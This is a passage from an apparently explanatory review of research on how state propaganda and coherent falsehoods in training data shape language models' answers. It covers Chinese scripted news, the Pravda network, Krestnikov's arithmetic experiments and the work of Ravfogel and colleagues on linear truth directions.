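The best evidence on training comes from China, where newspapers print scripts from the government as news. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. They found 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared long passages with scripted articles or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

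Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had usually spread to other parts of the web, where their origin was less obvious. A model that relied on the publisher's style or name would often have had little evidence that they were official statements. They also look like independent reports that agree, although many come from one script.

To measure the effect, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to predict the next token in Chinese text. One version received scripted news, another received unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third received random web pages. All versions then received the same assistant training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China, asked in Chinese, more favourably than the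 original almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and random pages had smaller effects. The original model answered that China is an autocracy when asked whether it is one, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy.

Since the number of documents was the same, a scripted article evidently had more influence than an unscripted one. Waight and colleagues suggest that consistent phrasing makes key ideas easy for a model to learn, as the coherence view would predict. However, they did not vary consistency separately. The scripted articles may have praised the government more, and frequency matching would then predict the same difference. The experiment also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were false.

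Evidence on the Pravda network is much weaker. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl. DFRLab predicts that the pages will influence future models, but could not test this because it used Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

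DFRLab did find older propaganda in that model. When given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, Llama continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. This result shows that the model memorised the article, but not that it internalised the claims. The model did not reproduce text from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held almost 10,000 pages from one of Doppelgänger's sites. Meta filters its training data, so it may have removed those pages.

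### What a falsehood has to explain away

Kelly and others who expect truth to win reply that a false account has to be consistent with everything else as well as with itself, which becomes harder as knowledge grows. A commenter on his essay compares this to a crossword, in which each completed answer limits the answers that cross it. A wrong answer may fit its own clue but conflict with the crossing words.

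A flat Earth, for example, conflicts with flight times across the southern oceans, the round shadow on the Moon during an eclipse and the stars visible from Australia. Pilots, astronomers and travellers write about these things for their own reasons, so their agreement is good evidence. Suppose the flat-Earth account takes 100 fewer bits to state than the true one, but needs a 20-bit exception for each kind of observation that conflicts with it. Five exceptions cancel its advantage, and with 50 it is 900 bits longer than the true account and still doesn't predict the next observation.

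This reply is strong when a claim has consequences in many kinds of text, when its writers did not get their information from people who believe the claim, and when the model uses the same account of the world throughout. Pages that never mention the dispute then support the true answer. A falsehood can avoid the growing penalty if any of these conditions fails.

Some falsehoods conflict with very little other text. When Conan Doyle wrote the first Holmes stories, the house numbers on Baker Street did not go as high as 221, so Holmes's address conflicted with a Victorian street directory but with almost nothing else written about London. A false middle name or a false account of a private conversation may conflict with even less. In these cases, the number of pages repeating the claim matters more than how well it fits the rest of human knowledge.

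A conspiracy theory may have many consequences and still not need a separate exception for each piece of contrary evidence. Someone who thinks that NASA faked the Moon landings can attribute every contrary report to the plot. But to predict what those reports contain, the believer still has to work out what people would have observed if the landings had been real. The hoax theory therefore includes most of the true account, plus a clause about the plot. It is longer than the true account by only that clause, however much contrary evidence there is.

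Governments can also keep a falsehood from being contradicted. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a multilingual model filtered Russian-language text on certain subjects. The developers argue that web text on these subjects tends to show a single official view because the law has suppressed the alternatives. Since 2023, for instance, Russian restrictions have effectively made it a crime to disagree in public with the state's position on LGBT rights. People who still write about such subjects may do so independently, but their agreement is weak evidence because those who disagree risk prosecution.

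Contrary text can also disappear for commercial reasons. Li and colleagues found that state media accounted for only 0.19% of English pages in FineWeb by 2025, but the share of those pages from government-controlled outlets had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. The share rose sharply after late 2024, mainly because independent outlets blocked web crawlers. The researchers applied their 2025 ratings of outlets to every year, but ratings from 2022 also give a large rise, from 33% to 82%. In Uyghur, state media supplied 17.8% of all pages, and more than half of those came from government-controlled outlets. Little Uyghur text may therefore contradict a false claim about Xinjiang, even if English pages do.

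Whether the English pages help depends on how far a model connects what it has learned in different languages. Waight and colleagues found that the extra training on scripted Chinese news had its largest effects in Chinese and smaller ones in languages that share some of its characters. They also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English and translated the answers so that raters could compare them in one language. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but chose it about half the time when the question was not about China. In a separate test judged by a language model, the gap was wider for GPT-4o than for the older GPT-3.5.

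The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model converges on whichever account is most coherent across all its text, although these chatbots had further training after next-token prediction, and two answers can differ in tone without contradicting each other. Chinese writers may also describe their country more favourably than English writers for reasons unrelated to state control. The pattern has persisted in newer models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports a test of GPT-5.5 on 38 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. The less open a country's media, the more the model's answers in that country's language favoured those in power, compared with its answers in English.

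## Whether the correct answer wins when both answers are equally frequent

Chinese and English news differ in style, subject and quantity as well as in their claims, so we cannot tell from a chatbot's answers in the two languages which difference matters. Krestnikov avoided this problem by pairing correct and wrong solutions in his own training text and varying only the kind of mistake.

Krestnikov has revised the results in the first version of his paper, whose abstract is still in circulation. In that abstract, he reported that models preferred correct answers to random errors up to 85% of the time, that a single false rule removed the preference, and that a second competing rule restored it, raising the figure from 47% to 78%. He has since found that his measure exaggerated the preference and accounted for all of that increase. In the current version, the largest of his main models gives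 correct answers 59% of the probability, where 50% would be neutral.

### Two solutions to every problem

The main training text contains 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. A program wrote out each solution step by step and checked it with mathematical software. For example, the correct solution for simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x expands the bracket to 6x + 15, then subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15.

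The program created scattered errors by replacing a step with a plausible but wrong calculation, which might turn the answer into 2x + 11. The next problem would have an unrelated error. The program created a coherent falsehood by applying one false rule to every problem of the same type. For instance, multiplying only the first term in a bracket always turns the example into 2x + 5.

Krestnikov trained models of 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters only on these texts, training each size from four random starting points. The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but process text one character at a time.

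### Why pair accuracy misleads

The first version of the paper relied mainly on pair accuracy, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. This works well when a false rule gives each problem a single wrong answer, because small random differences then decide each comparison, so a frequency matcher scores about 50%.

When the errors vary, a model that only matches training frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of $n$ equally likely mistakes a probability of $0.5/n$. Its pair accuracy is therefore 100% without any preference for the truth.

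Using the probabilities themselves instead of counting wins doesn't solve the problem if the comparison still includes only one wrong answer. The correct answer's share of the two probabilities would be

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5/n} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 92% when there are 12 possible mistakes.

The correct share avoids this by adding up all the possible wrong answers:

$$S = \frac{p(c)}{p(c) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i)}$$

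Here $c$ is the correct answer and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the possible wrong ones.

Memorisation also lowers pair accuracy but leaves the correct share at 50%. A model that remembers which mistake it saw with a particular problem gives that mistake the whole 0.5, so its pair accuracy drops from 100% to about 50%. A high pair accuracy may therefore mean only that the model has not memorised the errors.

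### Results with scattered errors

Krestnikov also used a second training text, in which each problem comes with only one solution, either correct or wrong. The table gives the results for both texts, in per cent.

| Parameters | Main text, scattered errors: pair accuracy | Main text, scattered errors: correct share | Second text, scattered errors: correct share | Second text, one false rule: correct share |
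|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72 | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 84 | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| 26 million | 89 | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| 86 million | 87 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answers get 59.0% of the probability on the main text and 59.4% on the second, as if each correct solution counted about 1.4 times as much as each wrong one. Nobody set that weight, so it is a case of implicit source weighting, and the strict frequency view did not predict it. But the weight is much smaller than the pair accuracy of 87.4% suggests.

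When the comparison included only the wrong answer from the training text, the correct answer got 77.6%. If these averages held for a single problem, the correct answer would get about 59 points out of 100, the mistake the model had seen would get 17, and mistakes it had never seen with that problem would get 24. The model had evidently learned what kinds of mistake occur without memorising most of the individual ones.

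By the formula for cross-entropy loss, splitting the probability 59 to 41 instead of 50 to 50 adds less than 0.02 nats per problem. Training therefore puts only weak pressure on the model to lose this preference, which might shrink with longer training. Krestnikov reports that performance levelled off after 3,000 to 4,000 of the 5,000 training steps, but his detailed figures are for pair accuracy, so they don't show whether the correct share had settled.

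On the main text, the smaller models show no preference for correct answers. Their correct shares are well below 50%, but this does not mean that they prefer mistakes, because a model that is bad at algebra gives probability to wrong answers even if it has only seen correct ones. Krestnikov measured this effect by training models on a related text without errors. The correct share should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million. This effect could hide a weak preference for correct answers in the small models.

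The preference begins at different model sizes on the two texts. On the second, it appears from 12 million parameters upward. Krestnikov therefore regards it as established at only one of the four sizes.

### Right answers without a preference

A model can print the correct answer even when it gives that answer much less than half of the probability. Krestnikov had each model attempt 500 problems, always printing the most likely next character. The 12-million-parameter models trained on scattered errors solved 46.7% of them, compared with 31.7% for those trained on a false rule. On the main text, however, models of this size gave correct answers only 31.6% of the probability. The correct answer could still be the most likely because many different mistakes shared the rest.

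The same effect allowed chess models to outplay the experts they were trained on. Abreu and colleagues note that it removes errors only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated, and a shared false rule makes them correlated.

The difference between training on scattered errors and training on a false rule was 10.3 percentage points at 3.5 million parameters and 17.3 points at 86 million. It also varied by task. At the largest size, models trained on scattered errors solved 70.4% of the factoring problems, compared with 38.3% for those trained on a false rule. For equations, the figures were 61.0% and 45.7%. No model solved any of the multi-step arithmetic, so the models could recognise some correct solutions that they could not write.

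*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar contrast for addition. The researchers trained a model on sums of numbers with up to 10 digits, then had it generate its own training examples for numbers of 11 to 18 digits. When they then trained it on 19-digit sums, it tolerated having up to 80% of the answers replaced with random numbers. At similar accuracy, the model's own errors did more harm than random ones, which the researchers attribute to biases in the model's answers.

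This supports the distinction between scattered and systematic errors, but it doesn't replicate the 59% result. The model could already add before it was given the random answers, and random 19-digit numbers hardly ever repeat, so the correct answer could easily be the most likely one even if the model gave it no extra weight.

### Results with one false rule

When the wrong answers follow one false rule, the correct answers' share on the main text is between 43.5% and 48.8%. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov suggested that results below 50% might mean models favour the simpler rule, since some of the false rules leave out a term. Krestnikov now attributes these results to answer length.

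The wrong answers were about 0.6 characters shorter on average, which gave them a small advantage because an imperfect model loses a little probability at every character. Among problems whose correct and wrong answers were equally long, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3% on the main text and between 49.3% and 49.9% on the second. Replacing single characters with tokens that can contain several characters raised the smallest model's pair accuracy from 43.5% to 49.3%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

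These results support the coherence view's main prediction, that an orderly falsehood does as well as the truth when it is equally common. They also suggest that the false rules may not have to be coherent with each other. In one test, addition always gave a result that was one too high, and subtraction a result that was two too low. These rules contradict each other, since adding 3 to 5 and then subtracting 3 gives 4 instead of 5. Even so, the smallest models did not favour the correct answers, with a pair accuracy of 49.0%. Apparently, it was enough that a model could predict the wrong answer to each problem.

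The number of altered steps does not explain why scattered errors and false rules gave different results. A false rule changed about three steps in a solution, while a scattered error normally changed one. When Krestnikov scattered errors over as many steps as the false rule altered, the smallest model's pair accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 47.2% for the rule. This does not show a preference for truth, because the scattered errors could still take many forms.

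### Two failed tests of compression

If models favour answers that compress well, making a false system longer to describe should gradually increase their preference for truth. Krestnikov designed two experiments to test this, and the first results seemed to confirm it.

In one experiment, the program picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. Each rule was short, but a description of the text also had to include which rule applied to which problem. This takes $\log_2 N$ bits per wrong answer when there are $N$ rules, or one bit with two rules and about 3.3 bits with ten. The table shows the results for models with 3.5 million parameters.

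| Number of false rules | Pair accuracy (%) | Correct share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 82.8 | 41.8 |
| 5 | 84.8 | 41.9 |
| 10 | 88.3 | 38.7 |

The first version of the paper presented the jump in pair accuracy between one rule and two as its most revealing result. But a frequency matcher would produce an even larger jump, from about 50% to 100%. The correct share hardly changed between one rule and two, then fell as more rules were added. A model this small may give probability to more wrong answers simply because there are more of them, so the fall does not show that more rules made the falsehoods attractive.

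The other experiment used a single rule that gave each problem one definite wrong answer and stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. Storing more numbers made the rule's description longer. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against that wrong answer rose from 55.6% with 1 stored number to 71.8% with 64, as the compression view predicts. Its share against all the possible wrong answers was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% with 1, 4, 16 and 64 stored numbers, respectively.

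The rise in the first of these measures came from the models' failure to learn the longer rules. A model that didn't know which wrong answer a rule would give spread its probability over many wrong answers, so the correct answer easily received more probability than the one the rule actually gave. The rise therefore reflects what the models could predict and doesn't measure how much total probability they gave to the truth.

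A third piece of evidence for compression also did not hold up. Krestnikov had compressed the correct and wrong answers with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and measured the difference in how well they compressed. Across nine experiments, larger differences went with higher pair accuracy (rank correlation 0.67). But adding false rules makes the wrong answers more varied, which makes them harder to compress and also raises pair accuracy. When he used the correct share instead of pair accuracy for the five experiments that varied the number of rules, the correlation was −0.90. Five experiments are too few to establish a reversal, but they don't support the original claim.

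Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn three claims: that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false system's description, that coherent errors do better than an even split, and that the preference exists at every model size. These failed experiments don't rule out an influence of compression, but they are no longer evidence for it.

The experiment with stored numbers also produced an exception to the finding that models do not filter out a single false rule. When the rule stored only one number, the correct share was above 50% at every size, from 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. Answer length can't explain this, because the average lengths were almost identical. This rule altered the solutions differently from the other false rules, and Krestnikov does not know which difference matters. The result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the coherence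 view, which would predict an even split.

### Errors that a model can learn to predict

A later experiment kept the possible wrong answers the same and changed how easily a model could predict which one would appear. The false rule added a number from a fixed list of ten to a product. For example, if the problem contains 23 × 14, which is 322, the rule might use the last digit of 23 to choose from the list. If the entry for 3 is 5, the text gives 327. A model can learn this rule by connecting the last digit with the number added.

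Krestnikov made the choice harder to predict by using the sum of two or three last digits. The hardest version used the remainder of a sum, the rule that no model learned. For comparison, he trained models on random errors, on a simple false rule and on text with no errors.

These models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and used a newer design, Qwen3. They answered problems that were not in their training text, so they could not succeed by remembering answers. The table gives the percentage correct for answers of equal length. A model that only matched answer frequencies would score between 50 and 51.3, because different errors sometimes produce the same text.

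| How the text chooses wrong answers | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| By a rule that no model learned | 56.1 | 54.8 | – | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| By a simple false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| By one digit, from a list | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| No wrong answers | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

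The rule that no model learned had almost the same effect as random errors, so a pattern the model can't find is, for practical purposes, the same as no pattern. When a single digit determined the mistake, the share of correct answers fell to about 7 points below neutral. When two or three digits determined it, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%.

Predictability therefore explains these results better than the length of the false rule. But the experiment changed compressibility along with predictability. Krestnikov notes that a rule based on one digit takes less space to store than a list of random errors, so a preference for compressible answers could still be part of the cause.

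The shares below 50% are doubtful evidence of a preference for the false rule, because at 474 million parameters the correct answer was still nearly twice as likely as the rule's wrong answer. If the averages applied to a single problem, the model would put about 43% of its probability on the correct answer, 24% on the rule's answer and 32% on other wrong answers, which the text never gives for that problem. A model that had fully learned both systems would put 50% on each of the first two and nothing on the rest.

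The model may therefore have given the correct answer a lower probability without giving the false rule's answer a higher one. Krestnikov can't tell these explanations apart, because he saved only the ratios between probabilities and deleted the models. The texts also contained different problems. His program used the same stream of random numbers to write the problems and to pick random errors, so each random error changed the later problems. The models may therefore have learned more mathematics from one text than from another.

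The shares above 50% are easier to interpret, because a lack of mathematical ability can only lower the correct share. But these models had seen less than half of their training text, so the preference might disappear with more training, once the models had learned how common mistakes are. Three billion parameters also add little when a model has seen so little text, so the results don't show how a fully trained model of that size would behave.

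The model's design may matter too. Against random errors, a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters had a correct share of 51.2%, almost no preference, while a Qwen3 model of almost the same size had 56.8%. The 86-million-parameter GPT-2-style model had only 45.5% on these unfamiliar problems, whereas the 59% result for that size comes from problems in its training text.

### When one side is more common

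A small preference for truth would matter little if a modest majority of false pages could overcome it. When the false answers followed one rule and made up 60% of the text, the smallest models gave the false answer a higher probability in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs when false answers made up 70% of the text, and to 90% when they made up 80%.

A model that matched frequencies perfectly would give the false answer a probability of 0.6 when it made up 60% of the text, and so would rate it as likelier in every pair. The models did so less often, probably because their predictions were noisy, so these percentages do not mean that they exaggerated the majority. The results do show that the truth loses any advantage when a false rule is equally frequent, and that the false rule wins once it is somewhat more common.

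Random errors had less influence than their frequency alone would give them. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on texts with one, two or four random errors for every correct solution. The table compares the correct share with the share of correct solutions in the text, which is the score a model would get by matching frequencies. The last column includes only problems whose answers are of similar length.

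| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct solutions in the text (%) | Correct share, all problems (%) | Correct share, equal lengths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 36.1 | 31.4 |

Even when correct solutions made up a fifth of the text, they received about a third of the probability. Their advantage over frequency matching did not shrink as errors became more common. It may have grown, but Krestnikov does not claim this because there were only two training runs for each row.

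This is better evidence than an earlier result that seemed to show the same thing. The first version of the paper reported that small models preferred the truth in 67% of pairs when only a tenth of the text was correct. The current figure is 59.9%, and Krestnikov no longer draws any conclusion from it because pair accuracy is misleading when the errors vary.

### Facts from Wikipedia

Mathematics is unusually orderly, so Krestnikov tried a similar test on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Software found the names of people, places and other things and replaced them in one of two ways. It either picked a random name of the same type each time or used the same replacement throughout the text, such as changing every "France" to "Japan" and "Paris" to "Tokyo". In the second version, the false paragraphs still agree with one another about which city is in which country.

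The models rated the original paragraph as more likely in about 70% of pairs with random replacements, but in only 46% to 49% of pairs with consistent ones. The first version of the paper treated the 70% figure as evidence that the preference for truth extends to ordinary text, but the current version draws no conclusion from it. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, which allows so many false versions that a model that only matched frequencies would have chosen the original nearly every time.

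Krestnikov tried to measure the correct share here on paragraphs with only one name, but could not. Each name still had about 2,800 possible replacements on average. A model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the true name 5.6% of the probability, compared with 4.0% for a model trained on random replacements. Both figures mainly reflect a small model's inability to guess which of thousands of names belongs in a paragraph.

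The consistent replacements are more informative, since each paragraph has only one false version. Like the mathematical results, they show no preference for the truth. Length remains a concern because the false paragraphs were about 28 characters longer and only 1% of the pairs had equal lengths.

This test also does little to settle Kelly's argument that falsehoods eventually conflict with other knowledge, because the program changed names consistently throughout the text and left almost nothing for the false version to contradict. In another experiment, Krestnikov added checks that connected the false rules to other kinds of problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% for the smallest models and from 51.4% to 60.5% for the 86-million-parameter models.

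One would expect this if outside evidence exposes a false rule, but he has only pair accuracy for this experiment. He does not interpret the smaller rise in larger models, because pair accuracy and the correct share generally move closer together as models grow. Adding correct problems from other areas raised pair accuracy on differentiation from 35% to 56% when they made up a quarter of the text, but it fell again when they made up half.

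### How much weight the results can bear

Krestnikov ran more than 500 training runs for this project without an institution or dedicated funding, and the paper is a preprint. He withdraws prominent claims in it, which makes the remaining ones more credible, and readers can check his explanation of why pair accuracy misleads with simple arithmetic. But the same person designed the tests, found the faults and chose the corrections. He has published the code, the programs that generate the texts and the results of individual runs, so other researchers can repeat the work. The later experiments took only about 45 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

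His earlier test on web text is weaker support than the first abstract suggested. In that abstract, he reported that a model with about a billion parameters, trained on educational web pages mixed with 8% contradictory mathematics, preferred correct answers in 77% of pairs when the errors were random and 47% when they followed a false rule. The current version lists the web-text model at 490 million parameters. In it, he also treats the result as purely descriptive, because he did not count the possible errors and only pair accuracy is available.

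The best-supported finding is that models did not filter out the simple false rules. This held in both mathematical texts, in two model designs and at sizes up to 3.08 billion parameters. Models of both designs have also preferred truth to scattered errors, but this preference is small and depends on model size and training conditions. Neither result shows how a large model would treat a dispute about history or medicine, where the possible errors cannot be listed and sources differ in many other ways.

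The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Krestnikov proposes repeating the experiment on predictable errors, using the same problems in every text, generating the errors from a separate stream of random numbers and recording each answer's full probability. This would make it easier to compare the models' mathematical ability and would show whether a learnable false rule makes the false answer more probable or only makes the correct answer less probable.

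## Whether true statements cluster in text and models exploit it

Krestnikov's experiments treat each problem separately, so they cannot show whether a mistake in one statement makes a model more likely to predict a mistake in the next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to do this from ordinary text. According to their truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

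If the hypothesis is right, a model could use the facts it already knows to predict how reliable the rest of a passage will be. It would not need the author's name or style, unlike the network in the persona experiments, where every line named its source.

### The evidence from MAVEN-FACT

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clustering in documents that Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) had labelled for a different purpose in *MAVEN-FACT*. The labels record whether each event, such as a battle or a resignation, certainly happened, possibly happened, possibly did not happen or certainly did not happen, or whether the text leaves this unclear.

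Ravfogel and colleagues kept only the events labelled as certainly having happened or certainly not having happened, which left 71,274 events in 2,913 documents. Of these, 2.09% were "certain-false", meaning that they certainly did not happen. If certain-false events were spread at random, two events from the same document would both be certain-false with a probability of 0.0209², or 0.00044. The measured probability was 0.0009, about twice as high, and with this many events the difference is far too large to be chance.

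But "certain-false" means that the text presents an event as not having happened, whether or not the text is accurate. The annotators judged events "based solely on the provided text, without considering external knowledge". In "The general did not surrender", the surrender is certain-false even if the sentence is true. In "NASA faked the Moon landing", the faking counts as an event that certainly happened. An accurate article about a cancelled festival might mention five concerts that never took place, and all five would add to the clustering.

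The documents also have few untruthful authors. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but they come from MAVEN, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. The test therefore shows that mentions of events that did not happen tend to occur together, but it provides almost no evidence about whether false claims do.

The clustering is weak. An event's chance of being labelled certain-false rises from about 2% to about 4% when another event in the same document has that label. By these figures, knowing one event's label removes only about 0.2% of the uncertainty about another's.

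The hypothesis may still be true, and conspiracy websites make it plausible. Testing it properly would require text in which fact-checkers had rated several claims by each author. The rest of the paper examines what a network would learn if the hypothesis held, and does not depend on the MAVEN-FACT figures.

### How much a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial world in which true statements always occur together. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its answer, a second subject and its answer. One example might be "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British", with each phrase standing for a single token. Every subject has one correct answer. A variable hidden from the network determines whether an example is true or false. In a true example, both answers are correct, and in a false one, both are random picks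 from all the possible answers.

The same words appear in true and false examples, so the network can't tell them apart by style. It can only tell them apart if it has learned the first fact. If an example begins by pairing "The capital city of France" with "Rome", it must be false, and the second answer could be anything.

The benefit of working this out depends on the truth rate $\rho$, the share of examples that are true. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.99 and there are 512 possible answers, as in the paper's main experiment. A network that ignores the first pair should give the correct second answer a probability of about 0.99. Its loss is then about 0.01 bits on each true example and 15.6 bits on a typical false one. A network that recognises false examples has no loss on the true ones. On the false ones, it spreads its probability evenly over the 512 answers, so its loss is 9 bits. Its average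 loss over all examples is about 0.08 bits lower than that of the first network.

With very many possible answers, the saving approaches the binary entropy of the truth rate:

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an example is true. It peaks at 1 bit when $\rho = 0.5$ and falls to 0.47 bits at 0.9, 0.08 at 0.99 and 0.01 at 0.999. These figures are upper limits for real text, because they assume that one statement completely determines whether the next is true.

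The incentive would be the same for a coherent falsehood. Suppose each subject had one fixed false answer instead of a random one. A network that ignored the first pair would then divide its probability between two answers, with an average loss of $H_2(\rho)$ bits on the second answer. A network that used the first pair to identify the kind of example could predict the second answer with certainty, which would again reduce the loss by $H_2(\rho)$. At a truth rate of 0.5, nothing would distinguish the true system from the false one. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this version, and they acknowledge that false claims in real text are not evenly spread over all possible answers.

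### How the network detects a mismatch

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. An attention layer adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector. Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a network with a single attention layer, simple enough that they could read its weights directly.

After training, "France" adds a signal for its stored answer, "Paris", and subtracts a signal for "France". "Paris" adds "France" and subtracts "Paris", so when the two appear together, the four signals largely cancel. If "Rome" follows "France" instead, "Rome" adds "Italy" and subtracts "Rome", so nothing cancels and the vector is longer. The vector's length therefore shows whether the answer in the text matches the one the network stored.

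The next step, normalisation, divides the vector by its length. Networks usually include this step to keep their numbers in a manageable range, but here it also changes how confident the network is. Suppose the signal for "British", the correct second answer, has size 3 and the rest of the vector has length 4. The whole vector has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so normalisation reduces the signal to 3/5, or 0.6. After a mismatch, leftover signals of length 12 bring the total length to $\sqrt{5^2 + 12^2} = 13$, and the signal for "British" falls to 3/13, or about 0.23.

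The network multiplies such scores by a constant and converts them into probabilities. If the constant is 10, a match makes "British" about 400 times as likely as an answer with a score of zero, while a mismatch makes it only about 10 times as likely. The leftover signal for "Paris" also reduces the probability of "British". In the paper's idealised version of the network, "Paris" and "British" have equal scores after a false opening.

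Normalisation also produces a linear truth direction, a direction in vector space along which a boundary separates true from false examples. Any signal that is the same in every example, such as the one that marks a token's position, shrinks more after a mismatch, so a linear probe can separate true from false examples by reading that signal alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the first answer, the idealised network has such a boundary only with normalisation. In a network that learned all its weights, their probes did no better than guessing before normalisation but succeeded after it.

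### What "true" means in this model

The network cannot check statements against the world. The answer that the researchers call true is the one that appears most often for a given subject in its training data, and the network would learn that answer in the same way if it were wrong. When errors are scattered, the correct answer remains the most common even if most examples are false. But if the false examples agreed with one another and outnumbered the true ones, the network would store the false answer and treat the correct one as the mismatch.

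This matters for writers who correct popular mistakes. Suppose a model has stored several common myths and reads a page that accurately refutes them. If real models compare statements in this way, each correction will conflict with a stored answer, and the model will become less sure of its stored answers for the rest of the page. An article that repeats the myths will make the model more sure of them. The artificial examples lack cues such as "contrary to popular belief", which refutations usually contain and a real model may learn to use.

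### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer networks with all their weights free to change, using 512 subjects, 512 answers and a truth rate of 0.99. Within the first 1,000 training steps, the networks had memorised the facts and gave the true second answer a probability near 1, even in false examples, where the text almost always gave a different answer.

The truth direction appeared much later and quite suddenly, after about 7,500 steps and nearly a million examples. At roughly the same time, the networks became less confident after a false opening. This order makes sense because a network cannot detect that "Rome" is the wrong answer until it has stored the right one. Memorising the facts also lowers the loss on each second answer by about 8.8 bits, while tracking truth lowers it by only another 0.08.

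A higher truth rate delayed the second phase, but the truth direction still emerged when only one example in a thousand was false. When no examples were false, a simplified network whose attention was always spread equally over all earlier tokens still developed the direction. Networks that could adjust their attention did not, because they learned to ignore the first pair, which did not help predict the second answer.

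The researchers repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people work. They paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false, and trained small transformers on the pairs. The networks again memorised the facts before they separated true from false. Each network learned only one type of fact, so this experiment does not show that a truth direction learned from sentences about workplaces would also separate true from false sentences about capital cities.

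### Tests on pretrained models

Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gave correct answers less probability after false sentences, as the hypothesis predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about the languages people speak, each preceded by others of the same kind. The loss on the correct answer was 1.52 nats higher after two false sentences than after two true ones, so the answer's probability was lower by a factor of about 4.5.

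This could happen even if falsehoods do not cluster in the training text. A prompt that pairs people with the wrong languages contains a pattern, and a model might continue it because it has learned to copy whatever relationship its context shows, without having learned that unreliable authors make several mistakes. The experiment confirms that false context affects later predictions, but it can't identify the reason.

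The researchers also found a linear truth direction in Llama. A probe separated true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. They then subtracted the average vector for false sentences from the average for true ones and added three times the difference to the model's internal activity at layer 11. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. The direction therefore affects Llama's predictions, at least for the kind of fact used to calculate it.

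They looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies saved during training. The table shows how often the model completed a fact correctly, how much less certain it was after four false sentences than after four true ones, and how well a probe of the model's activity predicted whether the preceding sentences were true. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe score |
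|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2 | 0.421 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 83.5 | 0.479 | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.518 | 0.83 |

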